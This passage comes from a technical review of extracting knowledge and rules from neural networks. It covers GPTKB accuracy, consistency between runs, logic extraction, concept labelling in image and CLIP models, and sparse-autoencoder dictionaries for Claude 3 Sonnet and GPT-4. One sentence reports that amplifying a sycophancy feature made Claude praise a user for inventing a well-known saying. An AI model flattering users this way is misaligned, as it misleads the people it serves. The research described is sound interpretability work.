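| Entities also in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |

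If every unconfirmed triple were false, the first version would contain about 70 million wrong triples and version 1.5 would contain 24.5 million. The first version seems to have fewer errors only because so many of its triples were undecided. In a separate comparison on about 20,000 entities per model, web searches confirmed 38 per cent of the triples from GPT-4o-mini and 78 per cent of those from the larger GPT-4o, so much of the improvement probably came from using a better model.

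Manual checks gave somewhat different error rates. In a sample of 100 triples from version 1.5, people judged 14 per cent to be wrong, which implies 14 million wrong triples in the whole version. In a sample of 200 from version 2.0, they found 3 per cent false or implausible, which implies about 1.2 million across that version, but that estimate rests on only six triples.

The accuracy of version 2.0 also depends on the new descriptions. When Hu and colleagues hid them from the judging model, the share of true triples fell from 92.8 to 80 per cent, not far above the 75.5 per cent for version 1.5. This suggests that much of the gain came from making facts easier to identify rather than from better recall. The descriptions are still a legitimate part of the knowledge base, because they specify which Munich a triple is about. The paper doesn't name the model it used, which makes the versions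 harder to compare.

The Wikidata figures are also rough. For the first version, a separate sample of 2,000 entities gave an overlap of 30.5 per cent instead of 37. An entity missing from Wikidata may still be real, and people could verify 96 per cent of a sample of entities from version 2.0. But the model also invented some entities. The first version contains a series of fictional characters called "Agent 71", "Agent 72" and so on, which the model seems to have produced by continuing a pattern.

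Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at version 1.5 in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. Its accuracy hardly changed from layer to layer, even as fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata. Of the seven subject areas tested, politics had the highest error rate (27.3 per cent) and places the lowest (17.5 per cent). Of 50 triples that could not be verified as correct, 32 had a real subject but the wrong object. One, for example, listed William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district.

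The audit also shows that such a knowledge base can help answer questions about the model it was extracted from. When asked how many people it knows about, ChatGPT gave no useful answer, while a query to the knowledge base returned 1.2 million. Dates of death in the knowledge base become rare after May 2024, which fits the end of GPT-4.1's training data.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, used the same recursive method to write encyclopedia articles instead of triples. They split a sample of the articles into single claims and found that Wikipedia supported 68.4 per cent of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, while 1.2 per cent were contradicted and 30.5 per cent could not be settled. The supported share fell from 94 per cent one step from the seed to 56 per cent six steps away, although the share of refuted claims stayed at 2 per cent or less. Saeed and Razniewski stress how rarely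 the model was contradicted, but without evidence either way, a correct obscure fact looks the same as a convincing invention. The 1.2 per cent should therefore not be read as an improvement on the 19.5 per cent for GPTKB v1.5, which also came from a different model and different rules for deciding when a claim counts as false.

### Running the same extraction again

If the triples describe something stable in the model, a second run should produce roughly the same ones. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this on three topics small enough to cover fully: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic, with the same prompts and the randomness setting at zero.

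All 30 runs ended on their own, which the full GPTKB runs had never done. A run on Babylon took about three hours and found around 1,670 entities and 11,700 triples. Whether a run ended depended on the model. Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also finished, but after four days Llama 4 Scout was still running and had produced 2.5 million triples about Babylon, most of them invented. DeepSeek-R1 and the European model Teuken 7B didn't finish either.

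The ten runs on Babylon found similar numbers of entities, but often different ones. The average Jaccard similarity between two runs (the number of entities they share divided by the number of distinct entities across both) was 0.33. At that similarity, two lists of 1,670 entities would share about 830, or half of each list. Similarity was higher for the most popular quarter of entities, at 0.51, and lower for entities missing from Wikidata, at 0.22.

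Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is consistent but variably expressed, though their data only partly support this. Counting near-identical names such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" as matches raises the agreement to just 58 per cent. In one pair of runs, 1,060 entities from the first run were missing from the second, and only 152 of these had a close equivalent there. The test for equivalence was strict, but most of the missing entities that the researchers examined were absent because the second run had never reached the entity that led to them. Small differences early in a recursive search can therefore cut off whole branches.

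The number of triples also varies for a single subject. For King Hammurabi, it ranged from 14 to 40. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 answers had about 21 triples each and another 32 had about 38. The 52 shorter answers contained only 79 different triples between them, so the model was mostly repeating the same triples.

Changing the seed entity or the randomness setting had almost no effect on the agreement between runs, but changing the language of the prompts had a large one. The number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, where the model kept generating longer names for things it had already listed until the researchers stopped it. After translation into English, the average Jaccard similarity between languages was only 0.06, partly because of machine translation errors.

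Some results suggest that the wording of a prompt matters, although Giordano and Razniewski did not test different wordings in the same language. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities have exactly 10 triples and 66,000 have exactly 50. The numbers 10 and 50 both appear in the prompt, so the length of an answer reflects the request as well as the model's knowledge. Saeed and Razniewski had models write articles from left-leaning, neutral and conservative points of view. This changed the vocabulary and the choice of subjects, but precision changed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

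Combining several runs gives a more stable result. Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping triples that appear in at least three of ten runs. This removes triples that come up by chance, but a model can repeat false triples as consistently as true ones.

### Turning the answers into Prolog

In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) extract knowledge from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 for use in Prolog, a programming language for inferring conclusions from facts and rules. Starting from a topic such as Plato, their system asks the model for related concepts and the relations between them, then repeats the request for each concept up to a chosen depth. It writes the answers as Prolog facts, adds the model's explanation of each as a comment and checks the syntax. Experts are then supposed to correct the file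 before anyone relies on it.

In a test on 25 topics from history, literature and philosophy, people checked ten lines from each file against reference works and found 99.2 per cent of Claude's lines and 99.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's correct. GPT-4.1 was 75.5 per cent accurate in GPTKB v1.5, so the choice of material must explain much of the difference. The test covered famous topics such as Plato and the First World War, and some lines only declared that a concept exists.

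Checking the extracted facts is difficult. An automatic comparison with Wikidata confirmed only 36 of 76. Of the 26 it appeared to contradict, 24 were correct but had been matched with the wrong entry, such as a film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. Garrido-Merchán and Puente put the corrected accuracy at 60 out of 62, or 96.8 per cent, excluding 13 facts that Wikidata didn't contain. Most of the unmatched facts were about who had influenced whom, which is where an expert's judgement would be most useful.

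Despite the notation, the files contain few rules. A line such as "implies(a, b)" is an ordinary fact about two names. Prolog can look up the pair, but it can't infer b from a unless someone adds a rule for using "implies". The researchers tested the finished programs only by checking that 25 files loaded and could return a concept. These programs are therefore closer to collections of triples than to the expert systems of the 1980s, which relied mainly on rules.

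Language models can also write rules. Dávila Quintero, in *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 four examples of emails that someone had read or skipped. It replied with two rules, to skip long emails and read short ones, which fit all four examples. But these rules describe the examples in the prompt and reveal little about what the model had learned beforehand. Dávila Quintero aims for rules that are correct in their own right, rather than for fidelity to the network's behaviour. His paper is a sketch with small examples and doesn't measure accuracy.

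### Facts that a model does not state

A missing triple is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. Two of the ten runs on Babylon produced the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, and the other eight produced none about it. Someone who did only one of those eight might have concluded that the model contained nothing about the creature. Saeed and Razniewski likewise warn against concluding from an omission in an article that the model lacks the fact.

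*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) supports this caution with evidence from inside models. It compared two ways of ranking possible answers to a question in three open models, one using the probability the model assigned to each answer and the other using a probe trained on the model's activations. It measured knowledge by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. By this measure, the probe found on average 40 per cent more knowledge than the model's probabilities showed. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

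A probe can find information that the model never uses, so this result doesn't prove that the model could have given the answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs, to improve a model's recall of facts without step-by-step reasoning. If a model begins to state facts that this training never showed it, either it had already stored them or it has become better at guessing.

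The triples that a model does state may also be guesses. A model asked for the nationality of an obscure person called Giovanni Rossi may answer "Italian" because of the name. The triple may be true, but it comes from a general pattern rather than a stored fact about this man, and the output looks the same in both cases.

### Facts without the reasoning that connects them

A knowledge base usually comes with rules of inference, and these can make it differ from the model it was meant to describe. For example, if A is the spouse of B, then B is the spouse of A, but only 16 per cent of the spouse triples in GPTKB v1.5 have a matching triple in the other direction. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 of the unmatched triples and asked GPT-4.1 for the spouse of the second person. It named the first person in 9 per cent of cases, gave no answer in 13 per cent and a wrong answer in the rest.

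Adding the rule that marriage works both ways would fill all of these gaps and make the knowledge base a better source of facts. It would also make the knowledge base a less faithful description of the model, which mostly fails to draw that conclusion. Earlier research had found the same weakness: models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when asked about B.

The same difficulty arises when an answer requires two facts, as with the mother of the singer of *Superstition*. A query to a database that holds both triples always returns her name. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models perform both lookups internally. It finds substantial evidence that they recall the first fact, that the singer is Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence that they then use it to find the second.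 How often they do both varies greatly with the type of question.

The triples alone aren't enough to predict when a model will connect two facts. Predicting this would require rules about the model's behaviour, tested on questions that need several facts at once. GPTKB's accuracy figures don't measure this, because the judges checked each triple separately against the web.

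## Using images and text together to give internal units a meaning

When researchers label a unit in a text-only model, they can test the label only against more text. A unit labelled "mentions of living rooms" may respond to an English phrase rather than the idea, and more English sentences won't expose the mistake. With images, a person can outline the lamps in a set of pictures and check whether a unit labelled "lamp" is active on the outlined areas and inactive elsewhere. If it is, the label has support that doesn't depend on wording.

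Researchers can also use text to test an interpretation based on pictures. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to photographs of zebra crossings. It may represent crossings or parallel stripes, since the photographs contain both. If the network also accepts text, researchers can input the words "crossing" and "stripes" and see which activates the unit.

*A Practical Tutorial on Explainable AI Techniques* (Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why such tests matter. A network that classified photographs very well had learned to recognise horses partly by a tag on horse pictures. When researchers put the tag on pictures of cars, the network classified them as horses. A rule that predicted "horse" whenever a horse was visible could have had high fidelity on the original photographs while describing the wrong cause. The researchers discovered the tag with heatmaps,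 which colour each part of an image by its effect on the output. A heatmap shows which region matters, but a person has to decide what the region means, and Bennetot and colleagues warn that this adds human bias.

D'Avila Garcez cites this tutorial where he suggests that multimodal networks are more promising for extraction, but it contains no experiment that pairs images with text. Bennetot and colleagues demonstrate each method on one type of data, such as tables, images or text. They mention that some of the methods can also handle multimodal data, and they list such data among the challenges for future work. D'Avila Garcez places the citation after his caveat that multimodal extraction remains a major challenge. The tutorial supports that caveat, but it doesn't provide evidence that multimodal networks are more promising.

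### Matching units to outlined concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the lamp test for convolutional networks. The researchers merged several image collections into one called Broden, in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. A program added colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

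A convolutional unit produces a map of activations for each image. Bau and colleagues run the network on all the Broden images and find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of locations. They enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the area above this threshold. They then compare the marked area with the outlines of each concept by calculating the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images:

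IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose the unit's marked area covers 10,000 pixels across the images, lamps cover 30,000, and 4,000 pixels are in both. The union is 10,000 + 30,000 − 4,000 = 36,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000 / 36,000, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and they label it with the concept that has the highest IoU.

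This cut-off is lenient. If only 1,600 pixels overlapped, the IoU would be 1,600 / 38,400, or just under 0.042, and the unit would still count as a lamp detector even though 84 per cent of its marked area lay outside lamps. The overlap would be far greater than chance, since a randomly placed area of this size would share about 150 pixels with lamps. But a rule that replaced the unit with the word "lamp" would be wrong most of the time the unit was strongly active.

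A much stricter cut-off, however, could reject units that mark only the labelled concept. Suppose sky covers 10 per cent of the pixels and a unit marks nothing but sky. The activation threshold lets the unit mark only 0.5 per cent of the pixels, so its IoU is 0.5 / 10, or 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The score is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to confirming that a unit's label is correct.

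They also asked people to judge the labels, using AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise types of place. Raters looked at 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The last two columns cover only the units that people had found interpretable:

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions that fit | Automatic labels that fit |
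|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the fifth layer, the method found a fitting label for about 138 of the 256 units. It did worst in the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures for which Broden has few suitable words. The raters saw only the strongest activations, which is also a weakness of the usual way of labelling SAE features.

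A label can fit the pictures and still describe them at the wrong level of generality. The method labelled one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". If the unit responds to lines, a rule that treats it as a crosswalk detector will mistake window blinds for crosswalks.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. If most mixtures matched some concept too, we would learn little about a unit from its label. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of the fifth layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because a network that first reverses it gives exactly the same outputs as before. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

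This result makes individual units in that layer much better candidates for symbols than random directions. It also shows that the labelling method, though lenient, doesn't find a concept in every direction tested. However, AlexNet processes only images, and the words came from people who had annotated pictures. The experiment therefore supports using labelled images to interpret a network, but it doesn't show that networks trained on both images and text are easier to interpret.

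### Concepts as directions

Some concepts may have no unit of their own but still correspond to a direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which lets a user define a concept with example pictures. About 30 pictures from a search engine were enough for some of the experiments.

To define "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The method runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures' activations from the random ones. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

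The next step is to ask whether moving an image's activations in that direction would raise the network's score for a class. If h is the score for "zebra" before the network turns scores into probabilities, and f(x) is the activation vector for image x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score changes as each activation increases. In a layer with two units, let the "striped" direction v be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is the dot product of the gradient and v. For a zebra picture with gradient (2, −1), it is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. For another picture with gradient (0.5, −1), it is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the same step lowers the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. The size of the sensitivity doesn't affect the TCAV score, so 0.001 counts as much as 4.

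Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless concepts by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They accept a concept only if a statistical test shows that its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value they expect from a concept with no relation to the class.

In two widely used image classifiers, red mattered for recognizing fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. A husky isn't part of a dogsled, but a network trained on photographs can learn to rely on whatever usually appears beside an object. The method can reveal such associations, which are missing from a list of class names.

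The vectors can pick up such associations too. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, perhaps because the example pictures showed suits and ties. How precisely a concept's name describes its vector therefore depends on the examples used to train it. Vectors for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, also point in similar directions. To separate them, a user can train the classifier to distinguish one concept from related ones, for instance striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, instead of from random pictures.

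A TCAV score links a concept inside the network to an output, which a label alone does not do, but it is not a rule. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that making a zebra picture slightly "more striped" would usually raise the network's zebra score for that picture. It doesn't show whether the network would classify a striped shirt as a zebra, or whether a horse needs stripes to be classified as a zebra.

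### One space for pictures and words

Network Dissection needs images in which the concepts are outlined, and TCAV needs a new set of images for each concept. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) pointed out that collecting such images may be impractical, and proposed using vision-language models so that a phrase could replace the examples.

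The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a caption into vectors of the same length. Training uses batches of N pictures with their captions. Let s(i, j) be the dot product of picture i's vector and caption j's vector, both scaled to length 1, divided by a learned constant called the temperature. Training minimises

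L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( e^s(i,i) / Σⱼ e^s(i,j) ) + log( e^s(i,i) / Σⱼ e^s(j,i) ) ]

The first term is small if picture i fits its own caption better than it fits the other captions, and the second is small if caption i fits its own picture better than it fits the other pictures. Suppose a batch has two pairs, the dot product is 0.3 for each match and 0.1 for each mismatch, and the temperature is 0.1. Then s is 3 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Each picture's own caption gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88 per cent, and the loss is −log 0.88, about 0.13.

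After training, CLIP can classify a picture without further examples by comparing the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a zebra". The same comparison can label units in another network. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) starts with a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of words. It records how active a unit is on each picture and uses CLIP to calculate how well each word fits each picture. It then gives the unit the word whose fit across the pictures best matches the unit's activity. If a unit is active on the first two of four pictures, and CLIP finds that "lamp" fits those two well and the others badly, "lamp" is a good candidate. Because nobody has to outline objects in the pictures, the list of words can be much longer than Broden's.

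Two other methods use the shared space to describe CLIP itself. SpLiCE, by Bhalla and colleagues (2024), represents the vector for a picture as a weighted sum of a few word vectors. This resembles an SAE, but the dictionary consists of words from the start, so it needs no labels. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) split a picture's vector into the contributions of the image encoder's attention heads, then searched for phrases whose vectors account for most of the variation in each head's contribution. Some heads specialised in a property such as colour, shape or location.

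The second method comes closest to the case d'Avila Garcez has in mind, because it uses words from one half of a multimodal network to describe the other half. It produces a list of phrases for each head. A head with phrases about colour presumably carries information about colour, but the phrases don't specify what the head does when a red object and a blue one appear together.

### Where words and pictures come apart

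Grounding one kind of data in another assumes that the network treats a word and the thing it names as related but distinct. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) shows that CLIP does not always make this distinction. One unit in its image encoder responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". The unit seems to represent an idea in whatever form it appears, but the same property lets writing override what else is in the picture. When the researchers attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

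Anyone describing such a unit symbolically has to decide what the symbol means. If it means that a spider is present, the rule is false for a page with only the word on it. If it means "a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man or the word", the rule may be faithful, but it no longer ties the unit to one kind of thing. The photographs of horses with tags raised the same problem in a network never trained on captions.

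*Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) also showed that picture vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. The training objective permits this because if every dot product between a picture and a caption fell by the same amount, each numerator and denominator in the loss would shrink by the same factor, and the loss would not change. Training only requires the right caption to fit better than the wrong ones, so a picture of a zebra can lie closer to a picture of a lamp than to the word "zebra". One can still rank words for a given picture, but can't treat a word's vector as an activation that a picture would produce. SpLiCE reduces the problem by subtracting the average picture vector from pictures and the average text vector from texts.

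A more serious weakness for rules is that CLIP and similar models often can't tell a correct caption from one with the same words in the wrong order (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022). "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same objects and action. Few training batches include both captions, so a model can usually find the right match by checking which things are present. Such a model can supply labels for statements about one object, such as dog(x) or striped(x), but it is a poor source of meaning for relations such as chases(x, y), which first-order rules depend on.

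Finally, a method that picks labels from a list can find only the concepts on that list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a low score if it matches a concept missing from Broden. A method that always returns the best-fitting word has a similar but less visible problem, because it labels even units with no clear meaning. A longer vocabulary covers more concepts but also adds words that might fit by chance.

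### From concepts to logic

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez combined concept vectors with Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) to get from labels to rules. In LTN, a predicate such as stripe(x) is a function that takes an input and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. They trained a linear classifier on a layer's activations, as in TCAV, and used its output as the value of stripe(x). The network's own output is the value of zebra(x).

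LTN then calculates the truth of whole formulas with fuzzy logic, the family to which Łukasiewicz logic belongs. "Not" works as it does there. In the definitions that Bennetot and colleagues give for statements with the values a and b, "a and b" can be the smaller of the two, and "if a then b" can be 1 − a + ab. Take the formula

∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x)

which states that every striped member of the horse family is a zebra. Suppose that, for a photograph of a zebra, equid is 0.95, stripe is 0.9 and zebra is 0.98. The condition has the value 0.9, so the formula has the value 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.98, or 0.98.

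The symbol ∀, "for all", becomes a kind of average over the available images. With truth values a₁ to aₙ, a common choice is

1 − ( (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives more weight to the images on which the formula has the lowest values, which moves the result towards the lowest single value. "For all" therefore covers only a finite set of images here and tolerates exceptions.

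Wagner and Garcez applied this to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They defined stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family using 150 pictures and 150 counterexamples for each. The formula about striped members of the horse family had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet images. They concluded that the network assigns any striped, horse-like object to the zebra class.

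That conclusion depends on what the 3,000 images showed, which the paper does not report. The formula is true for any image that does not meet its condition, such as a photograph of a teapot. If only 150 of the images showed striped equids, and the network failed to classify 60 of these as zebras, the ordinary average would still be 0.98, although the rule would be wrong for 40 per cent of the images that meet its condition. With p = 2, the same 60 failures would lower the value to 0.86. The figure would be easier to interpret with the value of p and a separate score for the images that meet the condition.

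Satisfying a formula is also only part of fidelity. The formula gives conditions under which the network answers "zebra", but the network may give that answer in other cases too. Wagner and Garcez also query the reverse direction, zebra(x) → stripe(x). If both directions held for nearly every image, the two concepts could replace the network's zebra output.

Even then, the rule might not describe how the network reaches its answer. TCAV measures how the output would change if the activations moved towards a concept, but the logical version uses the classifier only to detect whether the concept is present. Nearly all zebras have four legs, so zebra(x) → fourlegged(x) could get a high value even if the network ignored legs completely. One possible fix is to accept a concept into a rule only if it also passes the TCAV test.

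Users have to propose the formulas themselves, and checking a proposed rule is much easier than finding one that nobody expected. With 1,000 concepts, there are 499,500 pairs that could form the condition of a rule. Combining these pairs with the 1,000 classes in ImageNet's standard task gives about 500 million candidate rules, before counting negations.

### Putting a rule back into the network

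Having extracted a rule, Wagner and Garcez went on to complete the neurosymbolic cycle by changing it. Their example was the quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown striped coat. The network recognised it as a striped equid and classified it as a zebra. To change this, the researchers trained two more concept classifiers, one for black-and-white objects and one for colourful objects, and added the constraint

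∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x)

where bw(x) means that x is black and white. Before retraining, the constraint had a truth value of 0.09. An average this low is possible only if nearly all the images tested met the condition and violated the conclusion, so the test presumably used coloured, striped animals and not a general sample. After five iterations of further training, the value was 0.94. The network's value for "this quagga is a zebra" was then 0.08.

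A network could also satisfy such a constraint by no longer recognising stripes on a quagga, which would make the condition false and the formula true. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and Garcez (2024) call this kind of failure a reasoning shortcut, in which a model satisfies the logic with concepts that differ from what people mean by them. The network in their example did not take this particular shortcut. After retraining, "equid and striped" still had a value of 0.97 for the quagga, so the classification had changed instead.

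The 2024 paper repeats the quagga experiment from 2021 with the same figures. The experiment shows that a person can query a concept, disagree with the answer and change it. However, neither version reports how well the retrained network classified ordinary zebras or the other ImageNet classes. The authors warn that retraining often makes networks forget what they had learned, and a constraint about black and white could affect many classes besides zebras.

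More work with this method has used tables than images. Bennetot and colleagues give an example based on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants that researchers often use to study bias. The system trains a network to predict risk and divides people into classes by predicted risk. It then queries formulas stating that black and white people in the same class receive equal predictions on average. These formulas had a truth value of about 0.5 for the medium-risk classes, where the network predicted bad behaviour more often for the protected group. The very low and very high classes showed no significant difference.

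The researchers confirmed the disparity with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. They then added the formulas as constraints, retrained the network and repeated the queries. Bennetot and colleagues report that this reduced the disparities while accuracy remained high. Wagner and Garcez describe similar results on three data sets, about income, credit risk and repeat offending. In these experiments, raising p moves the requirement from equal treatment of groups on average towards equal treatment of individuals.

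These demonstrations of the cycle are more convincing because the researchers checked what happened to accuracy. But they are the least relevant to the question about images and text, because the columns of a table already have names, such as age or sex, so nobody has to find out what the symbols stand for.

Ngan and colleagues (2023) ran the cycle on convolutional networks and applied it to medical diagnosis. D'Avila Garcez explains that they used a trained network to build a decision tree and reasoned with the tree's rules when classifying new cases. An expert can ask what would have to change for a diagnosis to become unlikely, or whether a finding is necessary for it. The researchers then distilled the revised knowledge back into a network. Unlike the quagga example, this approach derives the rules from the network's behaviour, so the expert can revise conditions that nobody suggested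 in advance.

### Letting a program find the rules

NeSyFOLD, which Padalkar, Wang and Gupta introduced in 2023, automates the search for rules in a similar way. It records how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to each training image and converts the responses to "on" or "off". A rule-learning program then looks for a short list of rules that predicts the network's answers from these values. The rules form a logic program with exceptions. For example, a rule might classify a picture as a bathroom if filter 12 is on, unless filter 40 is on.

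At that stage the rules have numbers in place of concepts. NeSyFOLD names the filters by comparing the regions where they are active with outlined objects, much as Network Dissection does, so that "filter 12" might become "bathtub". One can measure the fidelity of the numbered rules before naming the filters, and a wrong name can't change it. Bennetot and colleagues also note that fidelity doesn't measure whether a description uses meaningful concepts. A program can predict the network perfectly and still mislead its readers if the filter called "bathtub" responds to white tiles.

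The logic program replaces only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognise a bathtub. The rules are also propositional, so they can state that a bathtub and a sink are present but not that one is beside the other.

In 2025, Padalkar and Gupta extended the approach to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a language model processes tokens. These networks have no filters to use as conditions in the rules, so they added a layer that training pushes towards having a few clearly active units per image, and learned the rules from that layer. As with Transformer Programs, making the network readable meant changing how it learns, so the rules describe the modified network.

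For large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, the methods with the most direct results produce labels rather than rules. Pach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder and found features that respond to a single kind of thing more consistently than the encoder's own units do. Activating one of these features changed what LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through CLIP, wrote about a picture. This links an image feature to an effect on text, which is the kind of link d'Avila Garcez's argument requires. Turning it into rules would mean specifying which combinations of image features and preceding words lead to which output. As with attention heads, the number of pairs to consider would grow with the product of the dictionary sizes, and rules for sentences about how two objects are related would need conditions with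 more than two elements.

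## What has been extracted from frontier-scale models

Most of the networks discussed so far have publicly available weights, but the leading laboratories keep the weights of their commercial models secret. Outsiders can collect triples from these models by asking questions, as the GPTKB project did, but nearly everything known about the models' internal workings comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published dictionaries of features, and Anthropic has also published graphs that trace how features combine to produce a particular answer.

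### Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. Earlier SAEs had come from much smaller models, and it was an open question whether the method would work at this size. The researchers recorded activations in the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three dictionaries on them. In each one, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many features were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens:

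| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary contains a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to both descriptions and pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The response to pictures is further evidence for the feature's label, an advantage d'Avila Garcez expects from multimodal networks. Templeton and colleagues illustrate this with selected features, so it is unclear how many labels could be supported this way.

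To check the labels against text, they had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each label fitted passages where the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). This tests a feature's precision but not its recall. They also changed features to see the effect. Setting a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its highest normal value made the model congratulate a user on inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses".

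The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that occurred more often in the training text were more likely to have their own features. Roughly, a dictionary with N live features had an even chance of including a concept that occurred slightly less than once in N tokens, which for the largest dictionary is about once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

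A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other features. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City, much like a rule that defines it by those two properties. But someone has to discover that the two features work together. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

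In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. Changes to the training method left only 7 per cent of the features dead. When the researchers replaced the original activations with the reconstructed ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute.

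The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on the usual measure, which compares the reconstructions with zeros. Suppose GPT-4's average prediction error is 2.0 with the original activations and 12.0 with zeros in their place. A score of 98.2 per cent then means an error of 2.18 with the reconstructions. Laboratories use a great deal of computing power to lower the error by 0.18, though this is small compared with the 10 points that the zeros add.

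OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, suggests that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features. It also says that many of the features found are hard to interpret and that there is no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

More features may not be enough. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries, where n is the number of features and k the number active at once:

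error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

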